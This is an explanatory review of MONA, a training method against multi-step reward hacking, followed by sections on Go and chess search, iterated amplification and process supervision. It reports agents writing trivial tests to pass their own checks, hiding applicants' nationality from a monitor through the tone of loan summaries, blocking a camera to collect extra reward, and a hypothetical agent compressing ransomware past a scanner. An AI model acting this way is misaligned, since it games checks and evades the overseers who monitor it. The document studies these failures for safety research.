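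The theorem depends on which arrows the diagram contains. If the manager waits until Tuesday to approve Monday's email, an arrow runs from Tuesday's situation to Monday's approval, and the agent again has an incentive to control Tuesday's situation. So the proof assumes that approval doesn't depend on what actually happens next, and developers have to arrange this in practice.

The researchers couldn't prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of hack. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step looks good on its own, and then be able to complete the rest within its short horizon. Looking further ahead also doesn't always earn more reward. In a small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the maximum, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

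In the blog post that introduced the method, Farquhar and colleagues add another concern, which they trace partly to Ngo's essay. An agent that reasons about its own situation might use a single step to commit its future selves to some goal. Training wouldn't reward this, but it might produce agents inclined to do it anyway. One reader compared the agent at successive steps to generations in an economic model, each of which acts in its own interest but can constrain the next. The team agreed that such conflicts could arise if the evaluator was bad enough.

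### Writing tests, then code

The researchers tested MONA in three environments designed to make multi-step hacks appear and be easy to see. MONA and ordinary training used the same feedback on each step and differed only in whether rewards from later steps also reinforced earlier steps. Because the ordinary agents also received step-by-step ratings, any hacking they learned shows that such ratings don't prevent hacking by themselves.

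In the first environment, the agent was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the expected output. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote a program and earned the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. This setup imitates a situation where developers need an AI's help to define success. The researchers kept a separate set of good tests to measure how well the programs worked.

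After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The program passed all ten tests. Leaving out the sort also saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to its reward. Later in training, the agent settled on repeating one test and writing programs that returned a constant.

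The MONA agent simply sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, MONA agents earned less measured reward than ordinary agents but did better on the separate tests. They sometimes produced trivial tests while exploring, but training didn't reinforce this.

In his interview with Lindner, Filan questioned whether the short horizon explained this. He argued that if the first step rewards only correctness, a trivial test earns as much as a thorough one and is easier to write. Lindner answered that nothing would push the agent towards trivial tests, and that the model didn't tend to write them at first. But he thought the main reason was probably that the grading model scored thorough tests slightly higher, despite its instructions. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded only correctness.

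Lindner considered this grader a fair stand-in for a person, who would also find ten identical tests odd. That seems reasonable, but it means MONA's success depended partly on a mild preference for good work, in the grader or in the model itself. Once MONA removed the reward for preparing a hack, that preference could determine what the agent did. An evaluator who slightly preferred simple tests might have produced a different result.

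MONA also left a one-step hack available. In the second step, an agent could write a program that listed the expected answer for each test instead of solving the problem. Some agents did this, and the researchers removed the incentive by penalising long programs. They argue that developers can detect and fix one-step hacks more easily than hacks spread over many steps.

The coding result also calls for caution because some of the improvement may have been the model recovering skills it already had. Gemini had trained so much on similar problems that it had little left to learn, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. Without this instruction, ordinary agents still learned to hack and MONA agents didn't, but the MONA agents learned nothing new either.

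### Hiding an applicant's nationality

In the second environment, the model decided on applications for a $5,000 loan. It summarised each application and then, seeing only the summary, accepted or rejected the application. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored the applicant's nationality. A monitor, again a copy of Gemini, penalised summaries that mentioned nationality or hinted at it.

With this data, an agent could earn more reward by disobeying. The researchers generated applicants and labelled each one "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of these labels at random. They then made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English. Cash flow predicted the label 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that used only cash flow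 could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

MONA agents scored about 0.4. Ordinary agents scored close to 1, although the monitor hardly ever penalised them. To check how the ordinary agents did this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, which left the correct answer the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely moved. The results were similar in all five runs of each method.

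The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary presented these figures as a sign of low debt when she was Welsh, but warned that she had "very little disposable income" when the researchers changed her nationality to English. Other summaries made a fairly good application seem doubtful by dwelling on what the applicant had left out, such as a credit history.

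Steganography is the hiding of a message in ordinary text. Researchers had produced it in language models before, but usually by suggesting it to the models or by using unusual training methods. Farquhar and colleagues believe theirs was the first case to arise from standard reinforcement learning.

They also checked whether this was really a multi-step hack by giving the agent's summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini, which got no further training. Early in ordinary training, the frozen copy used the summaries almost as well as the agent did, so the agent was mostly exploiting how any copy of the model reacts to a gloomy summary. Later the agent did much better than the frozen copy, because it had developed a code between its two steps that the frozen copy couldn't read as well.

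The revised paper reports that the researchers had mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's score in one experiment, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. Almost nothing changed, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. The researchers think Gemini was already so reluctant to mention nationality that it rarely tried to, and so rarely earned the reward.

So the penalty didn't cause the concealment. The paper nevertheless concludes that developers who train with a monitor's score over a full horizon should expect encoded reasoning. The loan experiment supports a slightly different and arguably more worrying conclusion, that rewarding the final decision was enough to produce a hidden signal even when training encouraged the agent to be open.

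### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid containing two boxes. The agent has to push a box into a hole in one corner, and a camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each move. The designer wants the agent to push in one box, but the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

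If honest delivery takes 6 moves and the hack takes 20 (these numbers are invented), honest delivery earns 0.94 and the hack earns 1.80. An agent that looks far enough ahead will therefore block the camera.

The researchers computed a policy that delivers one box as intended, and used the value of each state under that policy as the approval. Moving a box towards the camera postpones the delivery, so it gets slightly lower approval than moving it towards the hole. With this approval and a one-step horizon, the agent did what the designer wanted, but with longer horizons it increasingly learned to block the camera.

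The researchers then added random noise to the approval to simulate a less reliable evaluator. Agents with noisier approval needed longer horizons to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. Agents with no approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval, so a poor evaluator can be worse for safety than none.

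To test whether MONA worked only because its agents never came across the hack, the researchers started training with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. Training with MONA removed this habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. Since the agent began by hacking, MONA must have changed which behaviour training reinforced, not just which behaviour the agent tried.

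In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent had to line up one, two or three of them to hide the hole. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A developer who knew the length of the shortest hack could choose a shorter horizon. In practice nobody will know that length, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious guess.

As in the decoupled-approval experiments, the ratings came from a policy that could already do the task, so the results give little information about whether approval-trained agents can compete with planners on unsolved problems.

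A fourth environment produced no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit on what it should pay, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and the winning price. Each agent had the higher limit in half of the auctions. The researchers expected ordinary agents to take turns winning for almost nothing and MONA agents to compete, but both kinds ended up competing. Some ordinary agents briefly tried to collude, for example by opening at 0.0001 to signal a high limit and 0.01 to signal a low one. They never settled into colluding, perhaps because of problems with the training setup, so there was no stable hack for MONA to prevent.

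### When a frozen model supplies the approval

A tempting way to get accurate approval is to have another agent finish the task. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. This kept the agent from coordinating with its later step, because its own decision no longer affected the summary's score.

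The hacking still came back when the agent learned to write negative summaries for English applicants and positive ones for Welsh applicants, and the frozen model responded to the tone. When the researchers changed the applicants' nationality, the decisions changed too.

The incentive diagram explains this with a new chain from the summary, through the frozen model's decision, to the approval, so the agent gains by controlling that decision. The frozen model didn't have to cooperate or even detect the signal. The one-step horizon didn't prevent this because the approval included the result of the second step.

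### Six ways to construct approval

How the evaluator arrives at her approval therefore matters as much as the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues rank six methods, roughly from safest to least safe. Applied to the email assistant, they look like this:

| How the manager decides on her approval | What she may end up rewarding |
|---|---|
| She imagines finishing the job herself and asks whether the email would help | Only steps in plans she could carry out |
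| She predicts how useful the email will be if the assistant carries on | Emails that merely look useful to her |
| She asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Plans whose success the predictor foresees for reasons she doesn't know |
| She carries on from the email herself, in an accurate simulation or in reality, and uses the reward she earns | Emails that nudge her into completing a hack without realising it |
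| She lets the assistant carry on in a simulation and judges the results | Any hack that works in the simulation |
| She lets it carry on in reality and repeats the calculations of ordinary training | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

The safest method is also the most restrictive, because the manager has to be capable of the whole plan. The researchers expect that predicting the action's usefulness will often be the best choice, since people can usually judge a plan more easily than they can devise one and carry it out. They used this type of approval in their main language-model experiments. The experiment with the frozen model demonstrated the danger of the fourth method. They argued for the rest of the ranking but left it for others to test.

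Prediction markets, where the price serves as a forecast, show how hard it is to decide which sources of approval to allow. The launch post in January 2025 listed a prediction market as a permissible source because it forecasts an action's consequences without observing them. When a reader objected that people often can't tell why a market price is high, Farquhar and colleagues agreed that they could no longer claim, in that case, that individual humans understood the agent's strategy.

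The revised paper recommends prediction markets as a high-effort source of approval in one passage and warns about them in another, using the loan experiment as its example. A neutral summary leads to an expected reward of at most 0.4, while a summary that secretly reveals nationality can lead to a reward of 1. Traders who spot the hidden signal will bid the price of the second summary up towards 1 without having to explain why, and the evaluator will then approve the hack because of its high price.

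Lindner conceded the same weakness in his interview with Filan. A market that never uses real consequences can therefore be unsafe if it predicts them well enough.

### A learned evaluator in the camera task

In most practical uses, a learned evaluator would have to supply the approval. Heath (2026) made a first attempt to test this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He began with the results of the original training runs in which neural networks learned the camera task, then trained his own agents with a learned evaluator.

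| | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original runs | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, original runs | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned evaluator | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures in the first two rows come from data files that Farquhar and colleagues released with their code. They confirm the results of the original runs, but they aren't an independent replication.

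Heath's evaluator combined two simple statistical models. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second, so a move with estimates of 0.6 and 0.3 got an approval of 0.3.

Agents trained on this approval mostly failed at the task. Heath attributes this to too little training, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. His best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. If each step is one move in the game, that is about 31 episodes of the maximum 50 moves. Most of his settings also had only one training run. Heath, the sole author, discloses that AI coding assistants wrote and ran part of the experiments.

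Even a longer version of the study wouldn't test MONA's main claim, because this evaluator had learned to recognise hacking and subtracted points for it, and MONA is supposed to work when the evaluator can't do that. Others could use the study's public code with more training and a less informed evaluator, but for now the 0% is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

### When to use it

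In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train their current systems with MONA. They thought reward hacking was still easy enough to find and correct, and that the systems were too weak and their uses too low-stakes to justify losing performance. They recommended better monitoring first.

They also explained how monitoring could stop working. In their example, an agent learning to make money on a computer discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A basic scan of outgoing code will catch the ransomware. But if developers then use long-horizon training to penalise the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

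According to the researchers, a MONA agent wouldn't learn this trick, because compressing the code wouldn't seem more useful to the evaluator than leaving it alone. This assumes that compressing the code and sending it are separate steps. If a single action did both, avoiding the alarm would increase the immediate reward, so MONA would reinforce the trick.

Developers therefore have to choose the size of a step carefully. Farquhar and colleagues say that a step should be small enough for the evaluator to judge accurately, and safely smaller than any action that could do unacceptable harm by itself. A step might be long for a weak agent but might have to be very short for a strongly superhuman one, though Farquhar and colleagues don't know how short.

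They think MONA is most valuable when developers can't measure outcomes reliably and don't trust themselves to judge the steps an agent takes. It might be worth using earlier to protect one especially important safety property, if even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. They think it may become necessary, though not sufficient, for systems that can copy themselves or resist correction.

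The loss of capability remains largely unmeasured. MONA agents will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary agents, because ordinary training maximises total reward and MONA doesn't. MONA agents wrote better programs in the coding environment, but the researchers had chosen a task where maximising the reward led to undesired behaviour. Where the reward is accurate, as in Go, the researchers expect MONA to miss good strategies that surprise even experts, such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

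One reader of the launch post asked whether the evaluator could do as well by choosing the actions herself. The team replied that true performance rose during MONA training in both language-model environments, so the trained agents outperformed the model they started from. In the loan task, the evaluator was a copy of that model. In the coding task, comparing the agent with the evaluator is less fair, because only the agent had instructions to program badly.

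Another reader wanted to see MONA compared with ordinary training on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack. The researchers wanted this too, and had tried more realistic tasks at the start of the project, but they had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. They expected such training to be easier by 2025, but the core team had moved on to other work and hoped that somebody else would run the comparison.

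## Go and chess: choosing moves by a learned evaluator or by search

The MONA experiments left open how much capability an agent loses by not learning from distant results. Go and chess are useful for studying this because the rules determine who has won, so researchers can measure a program's strength precisely. They can compare a program that always plays the move its network rates highest, which acts much like an approval-trained agent, with one that uses a network to search through future moves. Nobody rates the moves in a way that a program could manipulate, so the games give evidence only about competitiveness.

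Researchers usually report strength as an Elo rating. A player rated D points above an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, which is 76% for a gap of 200 points and 91% for a gap of 400.

### Two networks and a search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board to surround territory. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network to narrow the search.

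A policy network gives each legal move a probability. AlphaGo's first policy network learned from about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, and it predicted 57% of them correctly. The second started as a copy of the first and played against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves it had played more likely if it won the game and less likely if it lost. AlphaGo's value network estimates who will win from a position. It learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game that the second policy network had played against itself.

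The second policy network, playing without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. But it still counts as a planner here, because it learned from the final results of games and so was not trained with a short horizon.

Tree search uses the networks to explore continuations. In each simulation, AlphaGo starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

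Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the probability from the first policy network, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the move, and N(s) counts all tries from that position. The constant c was 5. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, and uses that average to update Q for every move on the path. After thousands of simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

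The second term makes the search begin with moves a person might play, but its influence fades. Suppose a familiar move has P = 0.4 and an average result of 0.02, while an odd move has P = 0.0001 and is untried, so its Q counts as 0. After 100 simulations of the familiar move, the formula gives 0.22 for that move and 0.005 for the odd one. After 10,000, the values are 0.04 and 0.05, so the search tries the odd move. If its continuations turn out well, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to it.

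In a tournament between versions of AlphaGo on one machine, the first policy network alone had a rating of 1,517, and the full program had 2,890.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, in a mostly empty area on the right of the board. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, thought the move was odd at first, but then found it beautiful.

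Move 37 also changed the value of earlier moves. Kierulf (2016), a Go programmer, notes in the blog post *AlphaGo Don’t Care* that AlphaGo had already broken with professional habit at moves 13 and 15. Players usually make a move like the 15th much later, and only after strengthening their position at the bottom of the board. Kierulf thinks moves 29 and 37 made move 15 work, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. An evaluator rating move 15 when AlphaGo played it would have had to foresee move 37 to rate it highly.

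An evaluator who judged moves by what strong players normally do would have given Move 37 a rating near zero. A model trained to predict her ratings would have done the same, and an agent trained on those ratings would have learned to avoid the move. AlphaGo played it because its estimate of the results outweighed the low probability its policy network gave the move.

But the 1-in-10,000 figure measures how rarely people would choose the move, not whether they could recognise its merits. Google gives the same probability for Move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee found and which won him that game. Somebody with a few hours and AlphaGo's analysis of the continuations might well have approved of Move 37 in advance, but she would then have been using a search to decide on her rating.

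### The same network with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned without any human games. It had one network that produced both the move probabilities p and the estimated result v. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how the search trained this network. At each position in a game against itself, the program searched and recorded π, the share of simulations that went to each move. After the game, training adjusted the network to reduce

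(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

along with a penalty for large weights. Here z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the real result, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards the search's preferences. For example, suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 70% and 30%, but the search tries the first 400 times and the second 1,200 times. Training then moves the network towards 25% and 75%. The improved network guides the next search, which gives the network something better to learn from.

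After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without searching. Taken literally, the gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although nobody has played enough games to check this. The network alone was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat Fan Hui 5–0.

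A program can play Go extremely well without looking ahead during the game and still lose almost every time to one that looks ahead. The first program's skill also came from search, since each position in those 29 million games supplied a search result as well as the game's eventual winner.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict expert human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero, within its first 24 hours of training, defeated the program trained on human moves. This supports Ngo's doubts about relying on what people already understand, because the weaker player used the network that agreed with experts more often.

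### A chess program trained on an engine's ratings

An experiment at Google DeepMind is closer to training on approval. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a powerful chess engine, rate every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds per move to estimate the player's chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion ratings, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days.

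The researchers then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict these ratings. The largest had 270 million parameters. It predicts a rating for each legal move and plays the move with the highest one. As in TAMER, an evaluator that has already looked ahead supplies the ratings, the agent learns to predict them, and no later result affects the training.

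The largest model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It got every move right in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. The researchers suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In the researchers' own tournament, Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move had a rating of 2,711, so the model would score about 9% against its own evaluator. The tournament also included two programs that had learned through self-play and search, AlphaZero and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero:

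| | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Each program gained more than 400 points from search. Ruoss and colleagues warn against close comparisons between different programs because the programs differed in their training and inputs.

The model receives only the current position, with no record of earlier ones, so it could allow a draw by repetition. The researchers partly fixed this by checking whether the next move would cause one. The model also occasionally failed to win when it was far ahead. Stockfish's ratings treated every forced win as 100%, so a checkmate in three moves was rated the same as a checkmate in five, and the model could switch from one winning plan to another between moves without completing either.

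Each of those moves deserved its high rating, but together they didn't finish the game. An evaluator has to distinguish between making progress and merely keeping a good position. An email assistant whose manager gave full marks to every friendly message could similarly stay on good terms with a client for months without asking for a renewal. The researchers had Stockfish choose the chess model's move when the five best options all had predicted ratings above 99% and Stockfish agreed with those ratings, so the program sometimes used search in winning positions.

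A separate comparison is relevant to Hubinger's suggestion that an agent imitate the evaluator instead of seeking her approval. Small models that learned to rate moves solved 83.3% of chess puzzles, while those that learned only to copy Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since each position supplies about 29 ratings but only one best move. An agent can therefore learn much more from an evaluator's ratings of every option than from watching what she does, if she is able to rate them all.

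Stockfish could do this, and it could also search before answering. The experiment shows that an agent can play very well by choosing greedily when its evaluator is a strong planner. It doesn't show that the agent would do well with a person's unaided ratings, or that it could overtake its evaluator. Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a player much stronger than the engine it learns from. They consider this a safety advantage because the method is unlikely to introduce powerful, unexpected capabilities.

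### Search-free chess since then

Later networks have improved on this result. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, presents transformers designed for chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these networks outperform their own models of similar size with less computation. One of them, with 240 million parameters, can recognise a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break, and find the only move that draws.

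*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, another Leela network, as having grandmaster strength when it plays from its policy network alone. In the researchers' own small match, BT4 beat one player rated above 2100 by 5–0. BT4 belongs to a family of networks trained through self-play with tree search, so it is another network that learned from a planner.

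Other researchers still use engines as evaluators. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses ratings from Stockfish 17 to train a transformer that can choose a move in any position, including unfamiliar ones. The paper describes Stockfish 17, which uses search, as the strongest chess engine of the time. Search-free networks can now beat nearly all human players, but these results don't show that the networks have caught up with the best programs that search.

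### Looking ahead inside the network

A program without a search procedure might still look ahead within its neural network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs of this in Leela's policy network. They focused on puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to solve without considering future moves.

The network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could disturb one square at a time. Disturbing the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on which move the network chose. For example, if the best plan is to sacrifice a knight now and bring a rook to h3 two turns later, disturbing the activity on h3 should make little difference if the network considers only the knight's move. The researchers also found parts of the network that carry information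 from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. They then trained a simple probe, a small model that reads the network's internal activity, and it predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position. The network also may not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles that the network "forgets" and concludes that learned priors, its general expectations about good moves, can override the look-ahead.

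This shows that removing the search program from an agent doesn't necessarily remove the planning. It isn't evidence that short-sighted training alone produces planning, because Leela's network had learned from searches. Ngo, Shah and Hubinger had already agreed that training on far-sighted ratings could likewise produce an agent that plans internally.

The chess model trained on Stockfish's ratings is weak evidence of this. Among models with the same number of parameters, those with 16 layers solved 81.3% of puzzles, while those with two layers solved 54.7%. Ruoss and colleagues note that a deeper network can carry out more steps of a search-like calculation, but they didn't test whether theirs does.

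### Giving the evaluator something like a search

Stockfish could search before rating a move, but a manager reading a draft email has no such engine. Iterated amplification is a proposal for building her one out of earlier versions of the assistant. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a basic version that repeats the imitation training from the dispute with Ngo. Once the model has learned to match the answers that a person reached with its help, she tackles the next round of questions with the improved model. Christiano compared the process to AlphaGo Zero:

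| AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|
| The network suggests a move immediately | The model gives an answer immediately |
| The search consults the network many times and finds a better move | A person consults the model many times and finds a better answer |
| Training moves the network towards the search's choice | Training moves the model towards the joint answer |
| The better network strengthens the next search | The better model helps the person more next time |

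If training worked perfectly and continued indefinitely, the model would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Suppose each person asks the model three smaller questions, and the first model contributes nothing. One answer from the model then represents the work of four people after two rounds and 121 people after five.

Hubinger also considers a version based on approval. Before rating a draft, the manager might ask several copies of the current assistant what this client complained about last year, how similar clients responded to discounts, and what could go wrong with the draft. Training then adjusts the next assistant to earn high ratings from the manager and those copies. Hubinger suggests that deep-learning versions of TAMER or COACH could do this training. The horizon is still one step.

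This version might be more capable than the imitation-based one because, as Ngo also argued, the manager can reward an idea that neither she nor her helpers would have had. A Go expert, for example, might come to approve of Move 37. However, Hubinger warns that the method will look better than it is if convincing but wrong ideas take a long time to fail.

The new model also still has an incentive to fool the evaluator, and so do her helpers, because each of them learned by seeking the approval of an earlier person with earlier helpers. Hubinger concludes that it would be hard to guarantee that such a system's objective is safe. One proposed safeguard is to have the person and her helpers also estimate the risk that the new model will do something catastrophic, and to train the model to reduce that estimate. However, the model might only learn to hide its faults from them.

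Alternatively, the person could decide on her own answer first and then rate the model's answer by how close it comes to hers. According to Hubinger, this could lead back to the tree of people. It would also remove the reward for ideas better than her own, which was the reason for preferring approval.

### Judgement without a final score

The main objection to amplification is that errors may accumulate, and human judgement has no fixed rules to check them against. AlphaGo Zero's training objective had two terms. The first depended on z, the actual result of the game, and the second trained the network to match the search. Amplification has a counterpart only to the second. If AlphaGo Zero's search consistently overvalued some type of position, the program would lose games from it, and the value network would learn to lower its estimates. Amplification has no game result to correct the manager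 and her helpers when they overvalue a type of email, so they have to discover the mistake themselves.

She could add a term for whether the client eventually renewed, but this outcome reward would remove the protection that short-sighted approval provides.

If each of the 121 pieces of work in the five-round tree has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and one mistake spoils the final answer, that answer is right only about 30% of the time. If three helpers do each piece separately and the majority decides, the figure rises to about 96%. In practice, a mistake may not spoil the final answer, and people can check a doubtful answer in other ways. But copies of one model are likely to share its misconceptions, and a majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that all three helpers make. Turner and Ngo also disagreed about whether errors are independent.

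The task also has to be divisible into pieces that people can handle. Hubinger thinks that amplification could match other methods if people can always break a hard problem into easier ones, but would fall short if the problem needs flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. Move 37 may have been partly such a flash, although a Go expert can at least check it by following the continuations until the territory is clear enough to count. People who try to check a business strategy or a scientific theory this way often end up relying on another person's opinion.

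## Language models that reason and act: rewarding steps or rewarding results

Solutions to maths problems are easier to check than business strategies, and a language model can write them out line by line. A developer can therefore reward each line for being sound (process supervision) or reward the whole solution for reaching the right answer (outcome supervision). Approving single actions is a kind of process supervision, so comparing the two methods provides the best available evidence on whether approval-trained models can compete in current systems.

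Both methods often use a learned evaluator. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two types like this, for a question q and a response x made up of steps x₁, x₂ and so on:

Outcome reward model: p = ORM(q, x), the probability that the final answer is right

Process reward model: pₜ = PRM([q, x₁ … xₜ₋₁], xₜ), the probability that step t is right

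### Right answers for bad reasons

The 2022 DeepMind study *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* compared rewarding steps with rewarding results, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with whole-number answers. The researchers measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model got wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found a wrong step.

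In the most outcome-based training, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on the ones that reached the right answer. In the most process-based training, it imitated full solutions written by people. The team also built outcome-based and process-based reward models. For the process-based reward model, annotators compared 1,560 of the model's solutions with reference solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. A step was a major mistake if it was false, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution, so the annotators had to look ahead a little.

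One version of the training was very close to myopic training on approval. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one that the process reward model scored highest, and continued from there. Each step counted as a separate episode, as it later did in MONA.

| Training | How the researchers chose among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
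| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then the outcome reward model as reward | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then the process reward model as reward | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models rewarded for right answers got nearly as many questions right as models trained by imitation, and they needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per question instead of hundreds. But their reasoning was worse. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly answered 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

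The last two rows, which look like a tie, are a poor test of rewarding results against rewarding steps because the two reward models were so alike. The researchers had few human labels, so they built the process reward model by training the outcome reward model further. The outcome reward model had also more or less learned to judge steps on its own. Its predictions agreed with the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer.

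They also warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. A false step in mathematics seldom leads to the right answer, but in other work a bad step can help produce the desired result. For example, a reward model trained on the email assistant's renewals would learn to give high scores to invented deadlines.

The study contains one small sign that choosing step by step can make final answers less accurate. In early experiments, the team used a reward model to choose after every step instead of among finished solutions, and final-answer error rose by 1 to 2%.

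### A better judge of mathematics

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human effort. Labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting process reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. A five-step solution in which each step has a probability of 0.98 scores 0.90. If one of those probabilities drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.28.

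The researchers had a model based on GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem, then used a reward model to pick one. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and its lead over the outcome reward model widened as the number of solutions grew. On recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process reward model got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

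Those two reward models had learned from different data, so the team ran a more controlled test with smaller models. The large process reward model replaced the human labellers, and every small reward model trained on the same solutions. The labels stopped at the first mistake, so both kinds of supervision showed whether a solution contained a mistake, but only process supervision showed where. Process supervision did better with every amount of data they tried.

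This is strong evidence that rating steps produces a better judge, but little evidence that it produces a better agent, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. A judge can choose well among ordinary solutions and still fail when training pushes a model towards whatever the judge overrates, as the research on over-optimisation showed.

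### Step ratings that come from results

Having people label every step for every task is too expensive, so researchers looked for ways to compute the labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes the main approach, in which a model continues many times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. Math-Shepherd uses this method, and OmegaPRM uses tree search to do the same on a larger scale.

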